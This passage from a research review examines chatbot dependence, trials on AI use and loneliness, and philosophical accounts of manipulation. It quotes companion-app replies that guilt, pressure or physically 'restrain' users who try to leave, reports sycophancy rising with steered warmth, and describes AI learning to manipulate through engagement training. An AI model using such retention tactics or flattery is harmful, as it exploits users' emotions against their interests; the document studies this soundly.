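OpenAI must be using a much stricter test, because a 5% false alarm rate would by itself flag 5% of users. But if the 0.15% is a plain count of flags, even one false alarm per thousand users would account for about two thirds of it. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem, compares it to testing for a rare disease, and says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. The estimate could also be too low, since many dependent people never write anything that reveals their dependence.

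Nguyen and colleagues' detectors show how much less reliable flags can become when a behaviour is rare. They tested each detector on sets in which a fifth of the messages were real examples. In one of the best set-ups for emotional dependence, 79% of the flags were correct and the detector caught 78% of the real examples. In the full set of transcripts, only about 1.4% of user messages had that label. With the same error rates, only about 18% of the flags would be correct. The real figure might be somewhat higher, because the researchers deliberately chose half of the negative examples from messages that showed other reliance behaviours and were easy to confuse with emotional dependence. They warn against reading their scores as estimates of real-world precision.

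How much this matters depends on what the company does with a flag. If it asks 495 people who are fine whether they would like a break, it mildly annoys them. If it locks them out or makes their AI companion act coldly towards them, it may take away something that was helping. Nguyen and colleagues argue that companies should need stronger evidence for more intrusive steps, and that automatic detection alone should never justify a drastic one. They also point out that a company can only look for these patterns by monitoring very private conversations, and that it could use what it learns to keep people engaged.

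### Asking people directly

Researchers can use questionnaires to ask about things that transcripts leave out, such as whether someone has tried to cut down, is sleeping less, or could still do their job if the service closed.

Many early scales took the symptoms of gambling or social media addiction and substituted the name of a chatbot. Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) thought this approach suited language models badly and designed *LLM-D12*, a twelve-item scale. Six items measure instrumental dependence, which is reliance on a model for thinking tasks and decisions. The other six measure relational dependence, which is treating the model as a companion or as something with feelings.

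Measuring instrumental and relational dependence separately is useful because a person can have one without the other, and they call for different help. The employee who can't finish an email would score high on instrumental dependence and low on relational dependence, and the widower the other way round. A single total might give them the same score and hide how differently they use the assistant, as well as the fact that only the employee has a problem. A high score on either measure doesn't prove that anything is wrong, and Yankouskaya and colleagues don't present it as a diagnosis. A blind man who uses an assistant all day, for example, ought to score high on the instrumental half.

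People can also misjudge their own habits. Someone who has read a worrying article may describe an ordinary routine as dependence, and some of the 39% of American users who told pollsters they were growing overly dependent may have done this. Others who are dependent will insist that they could stop whenever they liked. Someone also has to choose the score at which a person counts as dependent.

In *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire* (2021), a deliberately satirical study, Satchell, Fido and colleagues reworded questions from well-known scales of social media addiction to be about spending time with friends. Under the usual scoring rules, 69% of their participants were addicted to their friends. Such scales can therefore misclassify ordinary social behavior as addiction. The risk is especially high with companion apps, because missing someone, thinking about them often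 and feeling better after talking to them are all normal parts of friendship.

### The dispute over "addiction"

People who call heavy chatbot use an addiction often rely on the psychologist Mark Griffiths, who set out six signs in *A 'Components' Model of Addiction within a Biopsychosocial Framework* (2005). Applied to chatbots, they are:

- salience: the chatbot dominates the person's thoughts and plans
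- mood modification: they use it to change how they feel
- tolerance: they need more and more of it for the same effect
- withdrawal: they feel bad when they can't use it
- conflict: it causes trouble with other people, with work or within themselves
- relapse: they go back to the old pattern after stopping.

Griffiths requires all six signs before he will call a behaviour an addiction. Researchers often use a looser standard and accept only a few, even though some of the signs are weak evidence. Charlton and Danforth studied players of an online game in *Distinguishing Addiction and High Engagement in the Context of Online Game Playing* (2007). They concluded that thinking about the game a lot, enjoying a buzz from it and wanting to play more could be signs of a keen player. Conflict, withdrawal and relapse were better signs of a problem.

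Some researchers have found those more serious signs among chatbot users. Nguyen and colleagues report that Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) found conflict, withdrawal, tolerance and relapse in teenagers' Reddit posts about companion chatbots, along with lost sleep and disrupted schoolwork. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe three types of chatbot addiction, centred on escapist roleplay, companionship and endless questions.

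These accounts are good evidence that some people struggle badly to stop, but not of how common that is, because people who stop easily have little reason to write about it. A Reddit post also can't replace a clinical interview.

Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret distress. A user who feels terrible after losing access to a companion might be in something like withdrawal, or might be grieving. Offering a different, equally good chatbot could help tell the two apart, because it should ease a craving for chatbots in general but do little for someone who misses one particular character.

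Some compulsive use may also be a symptom of a disorder that doctors already know how to treat. Sharma and colleagues found a group of users who kept asking Claude the same question about their health, relationships or morals, promising to stop and then asking once more. Claude often told them that this looked like reassurance-seeking, and many of them agreed but carried on. Therapists see the same behaviour in patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who ask their families instead. If these users have the same disorder, treating them for chatbot addiction would miss the anxiety that drives the questions, and they might go back to asking their families.

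The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder, which clinicians diagnose when someone has lost control over playing, puts it ahead of other interests and continues despite harm, normally for at least a year. There is no equivalent diagnosis for chatbots. To establish one, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and learn about their lives away from the screen. They can't do that with a week of Claude conversations or a donated transcript. Someone who keeps reinstalling a chatbot app can know that they use it more than they want to without waiting for this research.

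## What weeks of use do to attachment, loneliness and wellbeing

Transcripts and questionnaires show how people use chatbots, but they are poor evidence of how that use affects them. A man who chats every night may do so because he is lonely, or the chatting may have made him lonelier, and his answers would look much the same either way. Researchers can separate the two by randomly assigning who uses a chatbot, or which kind each person uses, and comparing the groups some weeks later. Since 2025, several teams have published trials of this kind with hundreds or thousands of people. The average effects are mostly small, and some seem to contradict each other at first.

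### Liking and wanting

The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge argued that addictive drugs can separate "wanting", the pull towards a drug, from "liking", the pleasure it gives. In their theory, repeated use can make the wanting grow while the liking stays the same or fades. A man who has smoked for thirty years may barely enjoy his tenth cigarette of the day and still go out in the rain to buy more.

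Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether something milder happens with chatbots. They measured whether people came to enjoy a chatbot less, miss it more and get no lasting good from it, because the three together would be more worrying than fading enjoyment alone. The excitement of a new marriage also wears off, and that isn't a bad sign if the attachment deepens and the couple keep benefiting from each other.

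### A measured dose of friendliness

They also wanted to control how friendly the chatbot was. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works. Using about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one friendly and one impersonal version, the researchers trained another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the model's numbers makes the replies warmer, and subtracting it makes them cooler. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, a freely available model from Meta, at five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. They used this method instead of written instructions to be friendly because a participant could have talked the model out of following those. In tests, the steered model hardly changed its manner when someone asked it to, while models with written instructions changed a good deal.

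The main trial had 2,028 British adults. Each was randomly assigned one version of the model and talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants were also randomly assigned either to discuss personal matters, such as health and relationships, or to debate government policy. A second group of 1,506 people had one session and answered a survey about a month later. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but people were not randomly assigned to one group or the other, so comparisons between the groups are weaker than comparisons within either one.

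After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the model was on a scale from 0 to 100. The warm models (those with a positive dose) led the cool ones by 11 points in the first session and by 4 points in the twentieth. About half of this change came from people growing to like the cool models, and the rest came from people tiring a little of the warm ones. Participants rated warm and cool models as almost equally helpful throughout.

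Every Friday, participants also rated how far they agreed with the sentence "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement, the main measure of separation distress, was 6 points higher with the warm models. It rose over the month in every group, slightly faster with the warm models, and mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Over the same month, participants' ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by almost 2 points a week overall. These ratings fell faster with the warm models, though the warm models kept a 10-point lead.

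The half dose of warmth produced the most engagement and attachment, more than the full dose. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that claims a childhood and gushes about every message may put people off. Models had become friendlier over the previous two years, and the typical model released in 2025 was closer to the half dose than to any other dose they tested.

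People may say they are attached without meaning much by it, so the researchers also tested their behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could say goodbye to the model or finish immediately for the same pay. About 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more separation distress than the rest (66 points against 36). The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session. But goodbyes were also fairly common with the coldest model, so the warm and cool models did not differ clearly overall. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

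People who had spent the month with a warm model were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. A single session had no such effect a month later. This is experimental support for the worry that long use changes the preferences people later use to judge it, though the change was modest and the researchers did not check whether participants went on to find an AI companion.

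None of this improved their health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into an emotional health score and a social health score. They report differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people vary on a scale. Someone in the middle of a hundred people who became 0.1 SD less lonely would overtake about four of the others. The difference between people using warm and cool models was 0.00 SD in emotional health and 0.04 SD in social health, neither reliably different from zero. Warm models raised people's mood by 2.5 points just after a chat, but this effect shrank over the month.

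All the participants talked to some version of the model, so this null result is about the effect of friendliness. It doesn't show that a month of talking to AI does nothing. The steering vector also changed how sycophantic the model was. In separate tests with somewhat stronger steering, the model gave sycophantic answers 37% of the time at the coldest setting and 89% at the warmest, so some of the apparent effect of friendliness may be due to sycophancy.

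### The 23% who wanted more and liked less

Averages can hide people who respond badly, so Kirk and colleagues also looked at each participant's trend in liking and in separation distress. Both rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the model more and miss it less. The remaining 23% came to like it less but were sadder each week when the conversations ended, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming.

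Calling these 23% dependent would be wrong, because the main analysis counted only the direction of each trend. It included people whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly. The approaching end of the study also made many people sadder. About 68% of participants had rising sadness and 41% had falling liking. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28% (0.68 × 0.41) would show both by chance. The actual figure was lower because liking and wanting still moved together for most people.

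Whether warm models made the pattern more common is a better question. Here the researchers use the "number needed to harm", a figure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who would have to use a warm model instead of a cool one for one extra person to show the pattern, and they put it at 23. Dividing 1 by that number gives the difference in risk:

1 / 23 ≈ 0.043

Based on the odds the researchers report, the pattern appeared in roughly 25% of people who used a warm model and 21% of those who used a cool one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Most of the people who showed it with a warm model would presumably have shown it with a cool one too.

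The difference was larger, about 9 percentage points, when personal conversations with a warm model were compared with policy debates with a cool one. Those personal conversations were the closest the trial came to a companion app. The number needed to harm was 11, meaning that about one more person showed the pattern for every 11 who had the personal conversations instead of the debates. "Harm" is a strong word for this, because nobody has shown that people with the pattern ended up in worse health, and participants were not free to chat for hours or give up sleep to do so. A longer trial with unrestricted use would be a much better test of whether the pattern leads to compulsive use.

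### Adding a daily chat, or taking AI away

Measuring the effect of using AI at all requires a comparison with people who use it less. According to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports one of the largest trials of this kind, with 12,365 French adults. The researchers asked half of them to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual.

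The people who chatted enjoyed it, but by the end of the month they were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the others. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the plan the researchers registered before the trial, set out opposite predictions. A daily conversation might help people sort out their feelings and give them more energy for others, or it might keep their minds on their problems and replace a call to a friend. The results fit the negative predictions. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation might sometimes reinforce a grievance or prolong brooding, and leave someone a little less inclined to go out.

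The trial was designed to detect a difference as small as 0.06 SD. With so many participants, an effect can be statistically clear but too small for most of them to notice, so we can be more confident in the direction of these results than in any alarming interpretation of them. Participants reported how often they had chatted, and the researchers never saw the conversations.

Another possible explanation is that the trial had people think about their own concerns every day, as well as giving them a chatbot. Someone who has to go over her worries every evening for a month may feel worse whether she uses software or a notebook. In Kirk's trial, people who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who debated policy, although both groups used AI equally often. It is harder to explain by brooding why people ate dinner alone more often, unless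 brooding also makes people stay in.

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They asked some participants to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the others for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

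Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also met more people in person and felt better supported. Their mood, general wellbeing and working time did not change measurably. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after everyone could use AI again, at 0.16 SD among those who answered the follow-up survey.

Few of these people had been using AI for company. For 84%, productivity was the most frequent use. While the assistant was unavailable, some described asking relatives for recipes or talking through ideas with colleagues. A man who asks his mother what to cook every Sunday also hears how she is, even if he only wanted a recipe. About 8% of the comments on social life mentioned turning to people for things the participants would otherwise have asked AI, while 42% reported little or no change.

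The trial by Zhao and colleagues was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.3 SD, so an effect a third of that size could easily shrink or disappear in a repeat. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI. The researchers adjusted for this difference and got similar results. The trial probably also missed the most dependent users, because people who couldn't face two weeks without ChatGPT were unlikely to sign up.

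People with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more from the break, but people who used it for more minutes a day did not. If time spent chatting made people lonely, one would expect the heaviest users to gain most from stopping.

### A chatbot, a stranger and a diary

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, studied 296 students in their first term at university, when many know hardly anyone. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal.

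Only the students who texted another student became clearly less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, against 2% with the chatbot and 2% with the journal, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). The chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return the sympathy when they were texting a person. Li suspects that being able to give support matters as much as getting it. Another, simpler explanation is that the human partner was also a new student on the same campus and might become a friend.

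UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* does report that students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. The researchers stress that they found no sign that the chatbot made anyone lonelier, and that it might be more useful to isolated people, such as some elderly adults, than to students surrounded by possible friends. But with about a hundred students in each group, they could reliably have detected only fairly large differences, by a rough calculation 0.3 to 0.4 SD or more, so they would have missed harm as small as Zhao's results suggest.

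Talking to a chatbot can also affect how people feel about their relationships with other people. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, report five studies with a total of 3,075 participants. In one, Americans talked to a sycophantic AI for three weeks. By the end, they were almost as likely to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social lives. When participants could choose between response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one. It made them feel most understood, though they didn't think its advice was better.

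Elster's account of sour grapes would predict something close to this. A woman whose AI tells her every evening that she was right about her sister may find it tiring when a friend asks what the sister said. Three weeks is a short time for such a shift, and the studies don't show how long it lasts once the flattery stops. The AI in these studies also affirms whatever people say, so the results can't be applied directly to an assistant that disagrees with its users.

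### Evidence of relief

The best-known evidence in favour of chatbots is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In its experiments, people felt significantly less lonely after one 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot, and talking to another person helped about as much. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that a chatbot told to be useless had no effect, and one that was helpful but not empathetic had only a small effect.

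In a further study, people talked to the friendly chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week and felt less lonely after the conversations. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the published version, attributes much of the relief to feeling heard. One participant wrote that it felt "really amazing to have someone (or something, I guess) listen". There is no reason to doubt that the comfort was real, and feeling better at the end of a horrible day is worth something even to a person who is just as lonely a month later.

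*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found benefits that lasted longer. The study split 486 American undergraduates into a group that got an app called Flourish for six weeks and a group that was put on a waiting list. The app's AI coach asks users how they feel, talks with them briefly and suggests something to do, often with other people, such as paying someone a compliment. By the sixth week, the students with the app scored 0.33 SD higher on positive feelings. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, and slightly faster among those with the app. Depression, anxiety and stress did not differ between the groups.

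Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and holds shares in it. The three researchers without such ties led recruitment and data collection, which helps limit bias. The waiting list is a bigger problem, because students given a promising new app may report feeling better partly because they expect to. Even so, the trial is a useful counterexample to the idea that weeks with a chatbot must leave people lonelier. Students used Flourish for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week, and the app repeatedly directed them back to other people.

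Other favourable results are harder to interpret. ICT Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* mentions South Korean students whose loneliness fell by 15% and social anxiety by 18% over four weeks of using a social chatbot several times a week. Cachia's waiting-list students also became less lonely during their term, so some of the South Korean students' improvement might have happened anyway. A pilot programme in New York gave an AI chatbot to nearly 1,000 older adults and reported a decline in loneliness. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist whom Osmonbekov quotes, doesn't think such a chatbot can replace the richness of relationships, "but it's not nothing". For a woman of 88 whose friends have died, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be television, and no trial described here compared the two for people like her.

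### Why the results differ

The researchers were mostly answering different questions. The table, which is this reference's own synthesis, shows what each trial compared.

| Trial | Comparison | Length | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm models with cool ones | 4 weeks | No clear difference in social health |
| Fréget and colleagues | A daily personal AI chat with life as usual | 4 weeks | Higher with the chats |
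| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI with one day without it | 2 weeks | Lower after the longer break |
| Li and colleagues | A chatbot with a fellow student and with a journal | 2 weeks | Lower only with the fellow student |
| Cachia and colleagues | A wellbeing app with a waiting list | 6 weeks | Slightly lower with the app |
| De Freitas and colleagues | A friendly chatbot with less friendly ones and with a person | 15 minutes, or daily for a week | Lower after a friendly chat |

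A chatbot's effect depends a good deal on what it is compared with. It could be better than nothing, about as good as a diary and worse than a new friend for the same student. Someone who would otherwise have gone out to dinner could be worse off using it.

Results also depend on when people are asked. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt around the time of a conversation, while Fréget and Li compared people's loneliness before and after weeks of use. A chatbot can relieve loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely someone is in general, and can even make them lonelier overall if it replaces a phone call. Li's students fit part of this pattern, since their mood improved but their loneliness hardly changed.

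"Loneliness" also covers several things. Fréget and colleagues asked how often people lacked companionship, felt left out or felt isolated, and separately counted the meals they ate alone. Kirk and colleagues combined loneliness and social contact into one score. But people can spend more time alone without feeling lonely, or feel lonely despite a busy social life, so a chatbot might change how lonely they feel without changing how much time they spend with others, or the reverse.

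Another difference is whether people chose to use AI. Random assignment gives the clearest evidence of cause, but participants may use AI in ways they wouldn't on their own. Kirk's participants were paid to talk on a timetable with a model they had not picked, and some of Fréget's may never have wanted to tell a chatbot about their feelings. A widower who installs a companion app because he misses talking to someone in the evenings might get much more out of it than these participants did, and might also find it much harder to stop.

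None of these trials could provide much evidence about rare, severe problems. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show heightened emotional attachment in a given week. At that rate, a trial of 2,028 people would include about three such users, and their results would barely change the average.

### Who turns to chatbots in the first place

People who choose to use chatbots heavily tend to be lonelier. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found this in a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT and could decide how long to chat. They used text or one of two voices, and talked about personal topics, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. They were supposed to chat for at least five minutes a day. Average daily use was 5.3 minutes, with individuals ranging from 1 minute to almost 28.

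Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot emotionally, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The differences between the types of chatbot were much smaller. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, voice users scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower for loneliness than text users on a four-point scale, and people given personal topics scored 0.03 points higher than those who chose freely. The benefit of voice was smaller among heavier users.

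The trial can't establish that longer chats cause loneliness, because researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topics but participants chose how long to chat. For example, a woman whose flatmate moves out in the second week might chat for longer because she has more empty evenings, and be lonelier at the end of the month even if the chatbot had no effect. Her loneliness score at the start wouldn't reflect the flatmate's departure. Loneliness across the whole trial fell slightly, as did socialising, but everyone used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

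Following people for longer helps to establish whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months, and the results depended on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to be lonelier later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not predict a later loss of connection.

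Lonely people may turn to chatbots and then become a little lonelier, which brings them back. But Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. An event such as a divorce could also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants answered all four surveys, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site.

Studies of companion apps have the same difficulty. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because these users had less contact with people. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) describes another Stanford study, of more than 1,000 Character.AI users, which found poor wellbeing among those with few people in their lives. People with few friends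 often have poor wellbeing without any chatbot, so this finding doesn't show how much the app contributed.

Crédoc, a French research centre, found that users of emotional AI have more active social lives than average and still feel lonely. For some of them, the problem could be that they have nobody they can talk to frankly, so advice to see more people may not address it.

Selection can make chatbots look better as well as worse than they are. People tend to open a companion app when they feel at their lowest, and most bad evenings improve somewhat on their own. A user who always feels better after half an hour with the app, and gives it five stars, may be crediting it with relief that would have come anyway. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues partly rule out this explanation, because people who talked to the useless chatbot did not feel less lonely afterwards.

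## When a chatbot's influence is manipulation

A woman tells her AI companion that she is about to leave, and it replies, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" She stays for another ten minutes. Whether the reply was manipulative depends on how it influenced her, so even a perfect trial of its effect on her loneliness wouldn't settle the question. The health charity's chatbot manipulated the smoker with its story of a dying father, even though he may live longer because of it.

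De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) took this reply from a real commercial companion app for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a study of what such apps do when users say goodbye. They call replies like this manipulation. Whether they are right depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers disagree about.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Most philosophers distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can assess, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that manipulation differs from both because it is hidden. A manipulator intentionally exploits a weak point in how someone makes decisions, in a way the person doesn't notice and couldn't easily discover. Digital products are well suited to manipulation because a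 company can learn a user's particular fears and habits from her data. An app that used that data to detect when she was loneliest and secretly timed its messages to those moments would be a clear case.

But some manipulation seems to be open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, uses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Susser and colleagues suspect that people like Janice's father are usually trying to hide what they are doing and failing. On their view, once Janice sees what he is doing, she can take it into account like any other influence, so he has only attempted manipulation. Klenk objects that the same sales patter would then count as manipulation only if the customer missed the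 trick. The view also suggests that governments should teach the public to spot tricks, when they should be dealing with the people who use them.

Noggle (1996) observes in *Manipulative Actions* that people who would never assault or steal from anyone often manipulate their friends and families. In his account, beliefs, desires and emotions should each meet certain standards. For example, a belief should be true, and an emotion should suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards. The 1996 version judges this by the influencer's own view of the standards, so a father who tries to make his daughter feel terrible is not manipulating her if he sincerely believes she ought to feel that way. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard.

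Nagging is a problem for Noggle's account because a teenager who asks for a new phone forty times can wear a parent down without creating any false belief or misplaced emotion. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), Noggle's more recent answer is that manipulation always works by causing a mistake, and that the parent's mistake is to act against their own better judgment.

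Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons to do so. Klenk's example is a meditation app that sends reminders. The designers aren't manipulating users if they chose the reminders because they show why a moment's calm would be worthwhile, but they are if they would have chosen them anyway to raise engagement. By this standard, much ordinary selling is manipulative. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. For example, parents may steer children who are too young to follow their reasons.

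A fourth approach treats manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. She could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Most philosophers who take this approach think only some manipulation is pressure, since a convincing lie can manipulate people without pressuring them.

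### Goodbyes on six companion apps

De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They found a farewell in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer datasets. Farewells were more common in long conversations and appeared in more than half of some of the longest, so a company that responds to farewells will mostly reach its most engaged users.

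The researchers then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model, GPT-4o, played the user for four exchanges and then sent a standard goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells", but no actual user was trying to leave. Two of the researchers sorted the apps' replies and agreed almost every time.

The researchers found manipulative replies to 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. The headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. An earlier version of the paper gave 43%, most likely because it left out Chai as well, since the other four apps average 43.4%.

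Flourish, the wellbeing app from Cachia's student trial, had no advertising and sold no premium extras at the time. An independent team should repeat the comparison because of De Freitas's ties to the app's maker. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot can be friendly without trying to keep people from leaving.

The table lists the six tactics, with results from two of the experiments that followed. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

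| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
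| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral farewell, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 46 |

### What kept people talking

The experiments involved more than 3,300 US adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. They then said goodbye, and Jessie gave either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. People could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes.

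All five tactics kept people longer. The paper's figure of "up to 14×" more engagement comes from the promise of "one more thing", which raised the average number of further messages from a very low base of 0.23 to 3.60. Time spent rose from 16 seconds to 98. The guilt-inducing plea kept people for 42 seconds.

Participants also rated how they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for "one more thing". Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after every tactic, but not the extra time, presumably because people sent short, angry replies. Neither guilt nor expecting to enjoy more conversation explained any of the effect. These explanations are less certain than the effects, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the emotions. De Freitas and colleagues had also doubted that anyone would feel very guilty about leaving a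 chatbot they had met 15 minutes earlier. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, "one more thing" worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. This is weak evidence of how someone would respond to a plea from a companion they had talked to for two years.

Much of the extra use that a company would record as engagement with Jessie was people trying to leave without being rude. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had answered a manipulative reply. In about three quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of the answers were polite. After repeated pleas, one participant reassured the chatbot and added, "You take care of yourself too".

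The tactics could also lose companies goodwill. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an invented company's app. The guilt-inducing plea raised their average intention to stop using such an app from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale, and their intention to criticise it to others from 35 to 62. They agreed more strongly that the company deserved to be sued (31, against 17 for a neutral farewell). The restraint tactic did even more damage. But "one more thing" had no clear effect on any of these measures, although people found it more manipulative than a neutral farewell. Customers may therefore tolerate the most effective tactic while punishing the cruder ones. However, participants were stating their intentions after a single message from an app they had never used, and users who are fond of a companion might be more forgiving.

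### How the accounts judge the plea

On Susser and colleagues' account, the plea to the woman at the start is probably a failed attempt at manipulation, because she can see that it is playing on her guilt. But she may not know that the app often answers goodbyes this way, or that the company earns more when she stays. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that people can be unaware of many things about an AI system, including how it was trained, and that it is unclear which of them matter. If being unaware of the company's motive is enough, the plea counts as manipulation.

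Noggle's approach gives a firmer answer if the standard is objective. "I exist solely for you" is false, because the model behind a popular app talks to many people. Her guilt is also misplaced, unless leaving hurts the companion. People dispute whether any AI system can have feelings, but nobody has shown that this one suffers when a user logs off. By the 1996 standard, though, it is manipulation only if somebody thinks her guilt would be misplaced, and perhaps nobody at the company has considered the matter.

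For Klenk, whether the plea was manipulation depends on why the app produced it. If the company wanted longer chats and didn't care whether users had any reason to stay, it manipulated her. If the model picked up the line from romantic fiction and nobody was trying to keep her there, it is much harder to identify a manipulator.

People who think of manipulation as pressure would readily call the plea manipulative, even if every word of it were true, because it makes leaving feel unkind without preventing it. More than half of the participants who replied to the plea did so politely, which suggests that the pressure came more from ordinary manners than from guilt.

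The promise of "one more thing" exerts hardly any pressure, so it is a weak case of manipulation on the fourth account. On Noggle's approach, it would count as manipulation only if the chatbot had nothing worth hearing. Susser and colleagues' account fits the promise better than it fits the plea, because a user may not realise that the delay is a tactic.

In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence that works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Noggle objects in an encyclopedia article that joining two ideas with "or" doesn't explain what they have in common. But Rudinow's definition is the most useful one for chatbots because it covers both a false promise of something interesting and a plea to stay that can work even on people who see through it. It does mean calling the kindness of someone who stays a weakness, which seems a little harsh.

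### Whether software can manipulate without intending to

Susser and colleagues say manipulation is intentional, and Klenk says it has an aim. A language model may have neither intentions nor aims, and the company may never have wanted its chatbot to plead. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the replies came from developers' instructions, from training or from something else.

According to Carroll and colleagues, AI systems can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. A model may imitate manipulative characters in its training text. It may also learn to manipulate if a company trains it to win clicks, viewing time or approval and manipulation helps it win them. Training on approval can produce flattery in the same way.

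A definition of manipulation might include four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to manipulate if doing so would raise its reward during training. A model rewarded for long sessions has an incentive to plead with users to stay, even if it never learns to do so.

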